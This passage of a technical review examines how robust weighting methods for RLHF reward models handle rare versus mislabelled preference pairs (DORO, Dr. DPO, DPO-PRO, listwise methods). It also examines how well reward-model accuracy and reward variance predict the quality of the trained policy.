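If the limit is on KL divergence instead, the weights change more smoothly. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) derives worst-case weights for this limit proportional to $\exp(\eta L)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ grows with the radius. The paper applies the weights to segments of a policy's responses, but the formula also works for preference pairs.

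Suppose a reward model assigns a reward gap of 2 to each of ten pairs. Nine labels agree with the model, giving a loss of 0.127 on each of those pairs, and one contradicts it, giving a loss of 2.127. The table compares three ways of weighting the pairs. The last column gives the ideal reward gap for a type of pair on which 90% of the labels agree.

| Weight | Odd pair's share of the weight | Odd pair's share of the gradient | Ideal gap for a 90/10 split |
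|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(L)$, worst case | 45% | 86% | 1.10 |
| Equal | 10% | 45% | 2.20 |
| $\exp(-L)$, best case | 1.5% | 10% | No limit |

Even with equal weights, the odd pair supplies 45% of the gradient, because the Bradley–Terry loss produces the largest gradients for labels that contradict the model. Worst-case weights increase the odd pair's share further, while best-case weights exactly cancel this extra emphasis. A filter that drops high-loss pairs removes the odd pair entirely.

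Worst-case weighting is right if the odd pair is a rare case with a correct label, since the model needs to learn from it, but best-case weighting is right if the label is a mistake. The loss is 2.127 in both cases, so we can't choose between them from the loss alone. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule gives the chance of a mistake, but it assumes that the model's gaps are correct, which is least likely on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

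The ideal gaps differ because both weightings distort the label frequencies. If a share $p$ of labels favours one response and the weights are $\exp(\eta L)$, the best-fitting gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{1+\eta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

for any $\eta$ above −1. With enough data and a flexible enough network, neither weighting would change which response ranks first on that type of pair. The choice affects rankings when data is limited or the network can't fit every type of pair at once.

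Smaller gaps can be useful when people disagree. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses worst-case training in case a model's users have different preferences from the people who labelled its data. In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, setting $\eta$ to 1 halves the gap from 0.41 to 0.20, and the optimal policy gives the minority's preferred answer 27% of the time instead of 12%. The effect would be the same if the 40% were labelling mistakes.

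### Trimming before taking the worst case

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured how badly wrong labels affect worst-case training. They worked with classifiers, not reward models. On one task, which was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, they had 5,049 training examples, and two forms of worst-case training were less accurate and much less stable than ordinary training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, worst-case training became accurate and stable.

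That result alone doesn't show that wrong labels were the cause, because a hard example can also have a high loss. The researchers got better evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset. Ordinary training became only slightly worse, while both forms of worst-case training became much less accurate and stable.

Their remedy, DORO, works on each batch as follows:

1. Sort the examples by loss.
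2. Leave out a share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses, as possible errors.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the rest, and update the model with them.

One version of the third step averages the loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining examples that have the highest loss. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

DORO relies on mislabelled pairs having higher losses than rare, correctly labelled ones. Suppose a batch has 85 ordinary pairs with a loss of 0.1, ten rare pairs with a loss of 1 and five mislabelled pairs with a loss of 3. Discarding the five pairs with the highest losses removes all the mislabelled ones, and the ten highest-loss pairs left are the rare ones. But if the rare pairs have a loss of 3 and the mislabelled ones a loss of 1, DORO discards five rare pairs, and the ten highest-loss pairs left are five rare and five mislabelled. If DORO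 had discarded nothing, all ten would have been rare pairs.

The table shows accuracy on the reoffending task and on a larger language task, detecting toxic comments. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any one group, such as people of one sex or race.

| Training | Reoffending, average | Reoffending, worst group | Toxic comments, average | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
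| Ordinary | 69.3% | 68.8% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Worst case (CVaR) | 68.5% | 68.2% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| DORO (CVaR) | 69.4% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 68.0% |

Without trimming, worst-case training lowered accuracy even for the worst group, which it is meant to help. On toxic comments, DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, although the confidence intervals for the worst group overlap. On a third task, with photographs of faces, plain worst-case training did raise worst-group accuracy, from 53.9% to 66.4%, but it lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. DORO raised worst-group accuracy on that task to 72.2%.

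Zhai and colleagues needed more than the training losses to get these results. They chose the best model and settings using a validation set with known group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. On the photographs, the best $\alpha$ was 0.25 although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, so they could not simply set $\alpha$ to that group's share.

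They also prove that no method can fully recover the best worst-case loss from contaminated data, even with unlimited examples. If extreme losses are limited only by a bound on their mean square, the unavoidable excess in CVaR can grow with the square root of the contaminated share, so cutting contamination to a quarter only halves the excess. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

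### Dr. DPO and the direction of its weights

Most work on worst-case methods for preference data trains a policy directly with DPO, without a separate reward model, so its results may not carry over to reward models. When Mandal and colleagues trained both with a radius of 1.0, their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell below chance, while their DPO policy's accuracy on data like its training set rose from 60.9% to 64.5%.

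Dr. DPO is a DPO method whose name stands for "distributionally robustifying" DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average of the DPO loss $L$ with

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-L/\beta')\right]$$

The method weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(-L/\beta')$, so pairs with a high loss count less. The paper derives these weights by finding the reweighting that makes the labels most probable. This is the best case, although the paper describes the method as optimising against the worst case. In the paper's example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the method gives them weights of about 2 and 0, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2. A worst-case reweighting would raise the total.

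Dr. DPO is therefore a noise-tolerant method. At the default $\beta'$ of 1, its weights are in the last row of the ten-pair table. At a $\beta'$ of 2, it doubles the ideal gap, which can roughly offset the shrinkage from random flips. But it also doubles the gap when the minority labels are correct, and at a $\beta'$ of 1 the ideal gap is unbounded for any majority, however small.

Smaller values of $\beta'$ can also prevent training from correcting the model's mistakes. With $\beta'$ at 0.5 and 70% of labels favouring response A, training moves the model towards A only if it already gives A a probability above 30%. Below that, the weights on the correct labels are so small that training moves the model further towards the wrong answer. This is most likely to happen with rare kinds of prompts that the model gets wrong.

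The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF for policies with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers ranked responses by their DPO scores. The corrected loss comes from *Provably Robust DPO*.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO's lead over ordinary DPO was 2.6 points without added flips and grew only to 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped. Wu, Xie and colleagues suggest that the method helps on the original data because HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels, which fits the error estimates described earlier. It is harder to explain why the win rate rose with the added flips while accuracy fell by 7.4 points. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred ones in 56.7% of comparisons when training used the original labels, and in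 61.7% when 40% were flipped.

None of these tests measured accuracy on rare kinds of prompt, which is where playing down high-loss pairs should do the most harm.

### Uncertainty in the labels alone

Worst-case training that reweights whole pairs changes how much each prompt and response counts, as well as each label. Another approach keeps the prompts and responses fixed and varies only the labels. Kim and colleagues argue that this avoids needless caution, because developers control how they collect prompts and responses, but uncertainty about people's preferences remains however much data they collect.

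In their method, DPO-PRO, a share $q$ of annotators prefers response A, and the worst-case share is

$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The sign is whichever goes against the model's current prediction. With $\rho$ at 0.1 and a model that favours A, training treats a 90/10 split as roughly 80/20, so the ideal gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.4. It treats any split closer than about 65/35 as a tie. The method therefore discourages confidence where annotators are divided, although, as noted earlier, it has no effect on single yes-or-no labels.

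Kim and colleagues trained a small policy on UltraFeedback without a separate reward model. They used an existing reward model both to supply the true preferences and to evaluate the results. The table shows how often that model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% switched | 60% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
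| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Contrary to the paper's text, DPO-PRO does not lead at every noise level on this measure, since both rivals did better at 30% noise. Its lead at 60% is weak evidence of noise tolerance, because most labels then favour the wrong response and a method can score higher by learning less from them. A language-model judge ranked Dr. DPO first with clean labels and with 30% switched, but last with 60% switched. Dr. DPO's weights should produce this pattern, because playing down the minority labels helps only while the majority is right.

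Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $L$ is the loss this model gives to a ranking, the robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,L(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}L$$

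The ranking with the highest loss puts the lowest-scoring response first and the highest-scoring last, so finding it only requires sorting the responses by score.

With two responses, this loss equals label smoothing when the model's prediction matches the label and the plain loss when it doesn't. In the ten-pair example with $\rho$ at 0.1, the gradient on each of the nine ordinary pairs falls from 0.12 to 0.02, while the gradient on the odd pair stays at 0.88. The odd pair's share of the total gradient rises from 45% to 84%, close to the figure for worst-case weights. Limiting the uncertainty to labels caps the model's confidence, which can help with noise, but it doesn't remove the conflict because a mislabelled pair keeps its full gradient.

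The researchers trained policies on UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses, again without a separate reward model. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table gives Kendall's τ on clean test rankings for policies with 8 billion parameters. "Worst-case DPO" is a reimplementation of Mandal and colleagues' method, with a radius of 0.1.

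| Method | Clean rankings | All with a close pair swapped | 40% with a wrong top response | All with a wrong top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| Worst-case DPO | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.282 | −0.056 |
| Listwise | 0.362 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| Robust listwise, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.347 | 0.327 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
| Robust listwise, $\rho=0.10$ | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.293 | 0.076 |

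The comparison between the two DPO methods is the closest evidence here to a direct test of the conflict in language models. Worst-case DPO did better than ordinary DPO with clean rankings and with swaps between close responses, but worse when the top response was wrong. With a smaller policy of 0.6 billion parameters, it also did worse in both tests with wrong top responses, but at that size it had no advantage with clean rankings. Serious labelling errors seem to make worst-case weighting harmful where it might otherwise help.

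The robust listwise loss with a radius of 0.05 lost a little accuracy on clean rankings and gained some on corrupted ones, though most of the gains were small. The useful range is narrow, since a radius of 0.10 did worse than the ordinary listwise loss in every column. In a separate experiment, a fixed reward model ranked responses that the policy wrote during training. A moderate radius also improved the policy, but the experiment didn't change how the reward model learned.

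### Telling rare pairs from wrong ones

Since the loss can't separate a rare pair from a mislabelled one, developers need other evidence, and the simplest is a label from another annotator. Suppose half of the high-loss pairs are rare cases with correct labels, half are mislabelled, and new annotators make independent mistakes 20% of the time. If a new label agrees with the old one, the chance that the old label is right rises from 50% to 80%, and a second matching label raises it to 94%. Collecting two more labels for only the tenth of pairs with the highest loss adds 20% to the number of labels. Relabelling doesn't work for biases that annotators share.

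A small trusted set, like those behind CleanRM's error estimates and the learned weights described earlier, can also help, but only if it contains enough of the rare cases. If 2% of 1,000 trusted pairs are of a rare type, accuracy on that type is estimated from only 20 pairs, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. With 200 such pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 points. Developers should therefore give rare types of prompt a larger share of the trusted set than they have in the training data.

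Knowing who labeled each example helps distinguish mistakes from rare cases, because the two produce different patterns of loss. If one annotator's labels have high losses on every subject, carelessness is a likely cause. If many annotators' labels have high losses on the same subject, the model's predictions on that subject are probably wrong. If a group of annotators agree with each other but consistently disagree with the model, their preferences may differ from those it has learned.

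When developers know which group each pair belongs to, they can also apply the worst case to groups instead of individual pairs. Jin and colleagues cite one such method, group-robust preference optimisation, which maximises performance on the worst group. A single wrong label then has little effect because it is averaged with the others in its group. But a group with noisier labels can still get too much weight. If everyone agrees on the right answers and 5% of one group's labels are random mistakes, the lowest loss any model can reach on that group is about 0.20. With 35% mistakes, it is about 0.65. Worst-case training would keep concentrating on the noisier group even after the model had learned all it could from that group's labels. Developers could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with its own lowest achievable loss, but they would need repeated labels or a trusted set to estimate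 that minimum.

### Experiments with shift and noise together

Experiments that train one reward model on deliberately corrupted labels and test it under distribution shift appear to be rare, and the two described earlier give conflicting results. In the BNRM tests, corrupted labels lowered a standard model's accuracy by 8.8 points on an unfamiliar benchmark, HHH-Alignment, and by 2.8 points on data like its training set. In the Collaborative Reward Modeling tests, they lowered a standard model's accuracy by 2.1 points on RewardBench and by 8.1 points on data like its training set.

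Neither experiment included worst-case training, and the worst-case reward model had no added noise. WARM, the weight-averaging method, does not require deciding which high-loss pairs to trust, but it can weaken rare skills.

A more direct test would keep one type of prompt at a few percent of the training data, flip a known share of labels, and train reward models with equal, worst-case, trimmed and best-case weights. Testing on clean labels would show how much accuracy each method gains or loses on the rare and common prompts. Varying the share of flipped labels would show the error rate at which worst-case weighting stops helping.

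## What reward-model accuracy predicts about the trained policy

Most of the experiments described so far compare reward models by accuracy, on the assumption that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. This assumption can fail if the test labels mark the wrong response as better, or if a policy learns little from a reward model that ranks responses correctly.

### Errors in the test labels

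If random mistakes affect a share $e$ of the test labels, a reward model that ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly will agree with this share of the labels:

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%. Two models that are right 90% and 85% of the time score 74% and 71%, so a true difference of 5 points looks like 3. Telling those two models apart with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many test pairs as it would with clean labels.

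Random labelling errors leave the ranking of reward models by measured accuracy unchanged on average, but biased errors can reverse it. Suppose 20% of the labels wrongly favour the longer response. A reward model that makes the same errors scores 100%, although it ranks only 80% of the pairs correctly, while a perfect model scores 80%.

Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison between responses from six language models. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group agreed internally, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time. The groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and the other differences involved ties. These 2,885 comparisons were probably easier than the rest, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of the full set.

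Yet both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the same order. Each model's win rate averages over many comparisons, so much of the disagreement cancels out. Changing the annotators still typically shifted the difference between two models' win rates by 2.6 points, and one pair of models was only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping ranks.

With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps between neighbours shrink. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one of ten evenly spaced models changes rank, and almost 100% for twenty. The same calculation gives 28% for six models, which matches the result of resampling the real data. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes equal gaps of 4 points and gives about 60% with the six models' real gaps. The 86% is a rough estimate, but closely spaced models are clearly easier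 to reorder.

A reward model's accuracy depends on the individual labels, so that accuracy can change even when the ranking of language models doesn't. Jha found that three language-model judges agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha didn't test reward models, but many of the reported differences between robust and standard reward models are smaller than these gaps.

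### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even with perfect test labels, accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this matters for policy training. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

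Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$. A simplified policy shows how the variance affects learning. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and a higher number makes that response more probable. Without a KL penalty, training changes the number for response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y|x)\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\right)$$

If every likely response scores close to the average, all these rates are close to zero and the policy barely changes. This can happen even when the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

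Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum training time for a given improvement in either the true reward or the reward model's score. The constant of proportionality depends on the size of that improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network, so the formula doesn't predict how many training steps a particular policy needs.

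The theory simplifies training by assuming that it follows the exact gradient in very small steps, whereas real algorithms estimate the gradient from sampled responses. The bound on training time applies to ordinary language models, but the proof that a less accurate reward model can make training much faster applies only to policies with a separate parameter for each response.

The bound is also only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards, which increases their variance and lowers the bound. The noise contains no information about quality, so any benefit must come from how it affects training. By contrast, *MMR1* (2025) shows that, for a basic training algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. But this improvement is in the score used for training, and true quality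 may not improve with it.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained policies from the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used the published reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the starting policy rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset.

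The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing the true rewards without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policies.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
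| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a learned model the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

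After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative values don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

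The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them also can't separate the two effects. The main evidence that variance matters separately comes from the compressed model. Testing accuracy on other responses can be misleading, since the trained model that was most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's responses.

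In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so the policies trained with it didn't achieve the highest true reward.

### What this could mean for robust training

Many robust training methods change the reward gaps, so they could slow policy training without lowering the reward model's accuracy. If a method halves every gap, the variance falls to a quarter and the bound on training time rises by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. But developers commonly rescale rewards before training a policy, which undoes any uniform shrinking.

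Rescaling doesn't undo uneven compression. In the Pythia experiment, the compressed model kept its low variance even after Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same scale. They didn't test robustly trained reward models, so the consequences for those models are an inference from the theory.

Penalizing a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently could plausibly slow the policy's learning. A policy's answers to one prompt often have similar content and differ mainly in wording. The penalty might halve the score gap between two such answers, from 1 to 0.5, but leave a gap of 4 between a good answer and an irrelevant one. Rescaling the scores based on a broad set of answers would hardly change either gap, so the reward variance across the policy's own answers would still be about a quarter of what it was without the penalty. If the lost half of the gap reflected clarity, the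 policy would take longer to learn to write clearly.

Label smoothing could have the opposite effect, because it compresses wide gaps the most. With an assumed error rate of 0.2, ideal gaps of 4 and 1 shrink to 1.32 and 0.57. Rescaling the rewards to bring the wider gap back to 4 then increases the narrower one to about 1.7. A policy whose answers are fairly close in quality would get a stronger signal than it would without smoothing.

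The training algorithm also matters. GRPO, a common choice, usually divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. This restores the spread on every prompt but magnifies any noise in the scores.

Slower training also delays over-optimisation, so it isn't always a disadvantage. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with adversarially trained reward models. These policies stayed closer to the starting model, as expected with weaker training signals, but a judge slightly preferred their responses.

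### Errors that help a policy learn

Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) show that some errors make no difference to a policy and others speed up its progress.

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The starting policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. By the formula for the simplified policy above, training increases the mediocre response's number at a rate of $0.2\times1.42=0.284$ and the best response's at $0.01\times1.62=0.016$. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first. Once it writes little else, the reward variance is close to zero and progress nearly stops.

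If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The mediocre response's number starts to fall slightly, and the best response's number rises at a rate of 0.020. This reward model is less accurate, but the policy moves directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof uses a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt.

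A reward-model error usually has little effect on the trained policy if the response scores below the policy's average, because training makes such a response less likely anyway. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response, at least until training makes that response more common. The most harmful errors give high scores to bad responses.

Shang and colleagues use this to adjust the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking doesn't count against the reward model if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But it has to be calculated separately for each policy, so it can't produce a single ranking of reward models that applies to all policies.

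### The accuracy paradox

In an early experiment, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They trained policies from T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied each model's accuracy by training it for different numbers of steps.

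The design doesn't rule out other explanations. Training a reward model for longer makes it more accurate, but can also change the size of its scores and how much it relies on particular features. Chen and colleagues also evaluated the policies with other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate. The most accurate reward models they used for training reached 69% to 77%, so the models used for evaluation were hardly more reliable than the ones being tested.

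Chen and colleagues also picked the best policy from many combinations of reward-model accuracy and training length. Even if chance had decided which policy was best, it would probably have come from a less accurate reward model, because only one reward model can be the most accurate. They acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

They suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but it fits their results only partly. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate models for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Later work by Razin and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, but it doesn't show that moderate accuracy is best.

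### How well benchmarks predict the result

Several groups have measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the quality of the responses it helps produce. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies. They then compared accuracy with the quality of responses from best-of-$n$ sampling and from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

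Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preference pairs and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. They used nine reward models to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

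The largest of these studies is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with the results of using each model to choose the best of 16 responses, and it also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. The table also includes the test by Shang and colleagues, who trained four policies with each of 13 reward models.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
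|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-$n$ | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on responses the reward model ranked | 9 | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Weak above a low threshold |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The studies use different tasks and measures of quality, so small differences between the correlations mean little. But in the two studies that tested both methods, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-$n$ better than those of reinforcement learning.

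The result from Frick and colleagues is only an apparent exception. It comes from policy training, but their procedure is closer to best-of-$n$ than to PPO in two respects. The size of the reward model's scores had no effect, and the reward model never scored responses from a changed policy. It only ranked 16 responses from the starting model, and the policy then trained with DPO on the top response and a randomly chosen lower one.

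With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared many measures on many types of prompt, which makes it more likely that the best measure did well partly by chance. Still, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor they found. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes. Four of the nine trained policies, including the one trained with the largest reward model, scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

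A reward model's lowest score across prompt types predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness on any one type of prompt. If so, a robust method that raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on safety prompts, as some of the causal methods did, could produce a worse policy.

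In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies. The scores were useful mainly for identifying poor reward models. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. Reward models that look equal here could therefore differ in how soon over-optimisation begins.

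Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO. The largest drops occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different language models. For example, a reward model built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama often failed to improve a policy built on Tulu, another fine-tuned version of Llama. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

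### Why best-of-n and policy training differ

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, not the gaps between them, so a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the $n$ responses. In reinforcement learning, the size of each score affects how strongly the policy changes, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce different policies.

Best-of-16 also limits how far the responses can shift, because every candidate comes from the unchanged starting model and no response can become more than 16 times as probable as it was. A policy in training has no such limit, so it can move much further towards responses that the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their best-of-16 test and PPO runs used the same starting model, but benchmark scores remained a good guide only in best-of-16.

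The ranking errors that matter most also depend on the optimization method. Wen and colleagues grouped responses by true reward and calculated accuracy separately for pairs from different groups. The most useful pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-$n$, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. A trained policy writes fewer poor responses, so it benefits more from a reward model that can tell good answers from very good ones. A test made up mostly of obvious mistakes gives little information about this ability.

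Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on responses from the starting policy didn't consistently improve predictions, perhaps because those responses also become outdated during training. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.
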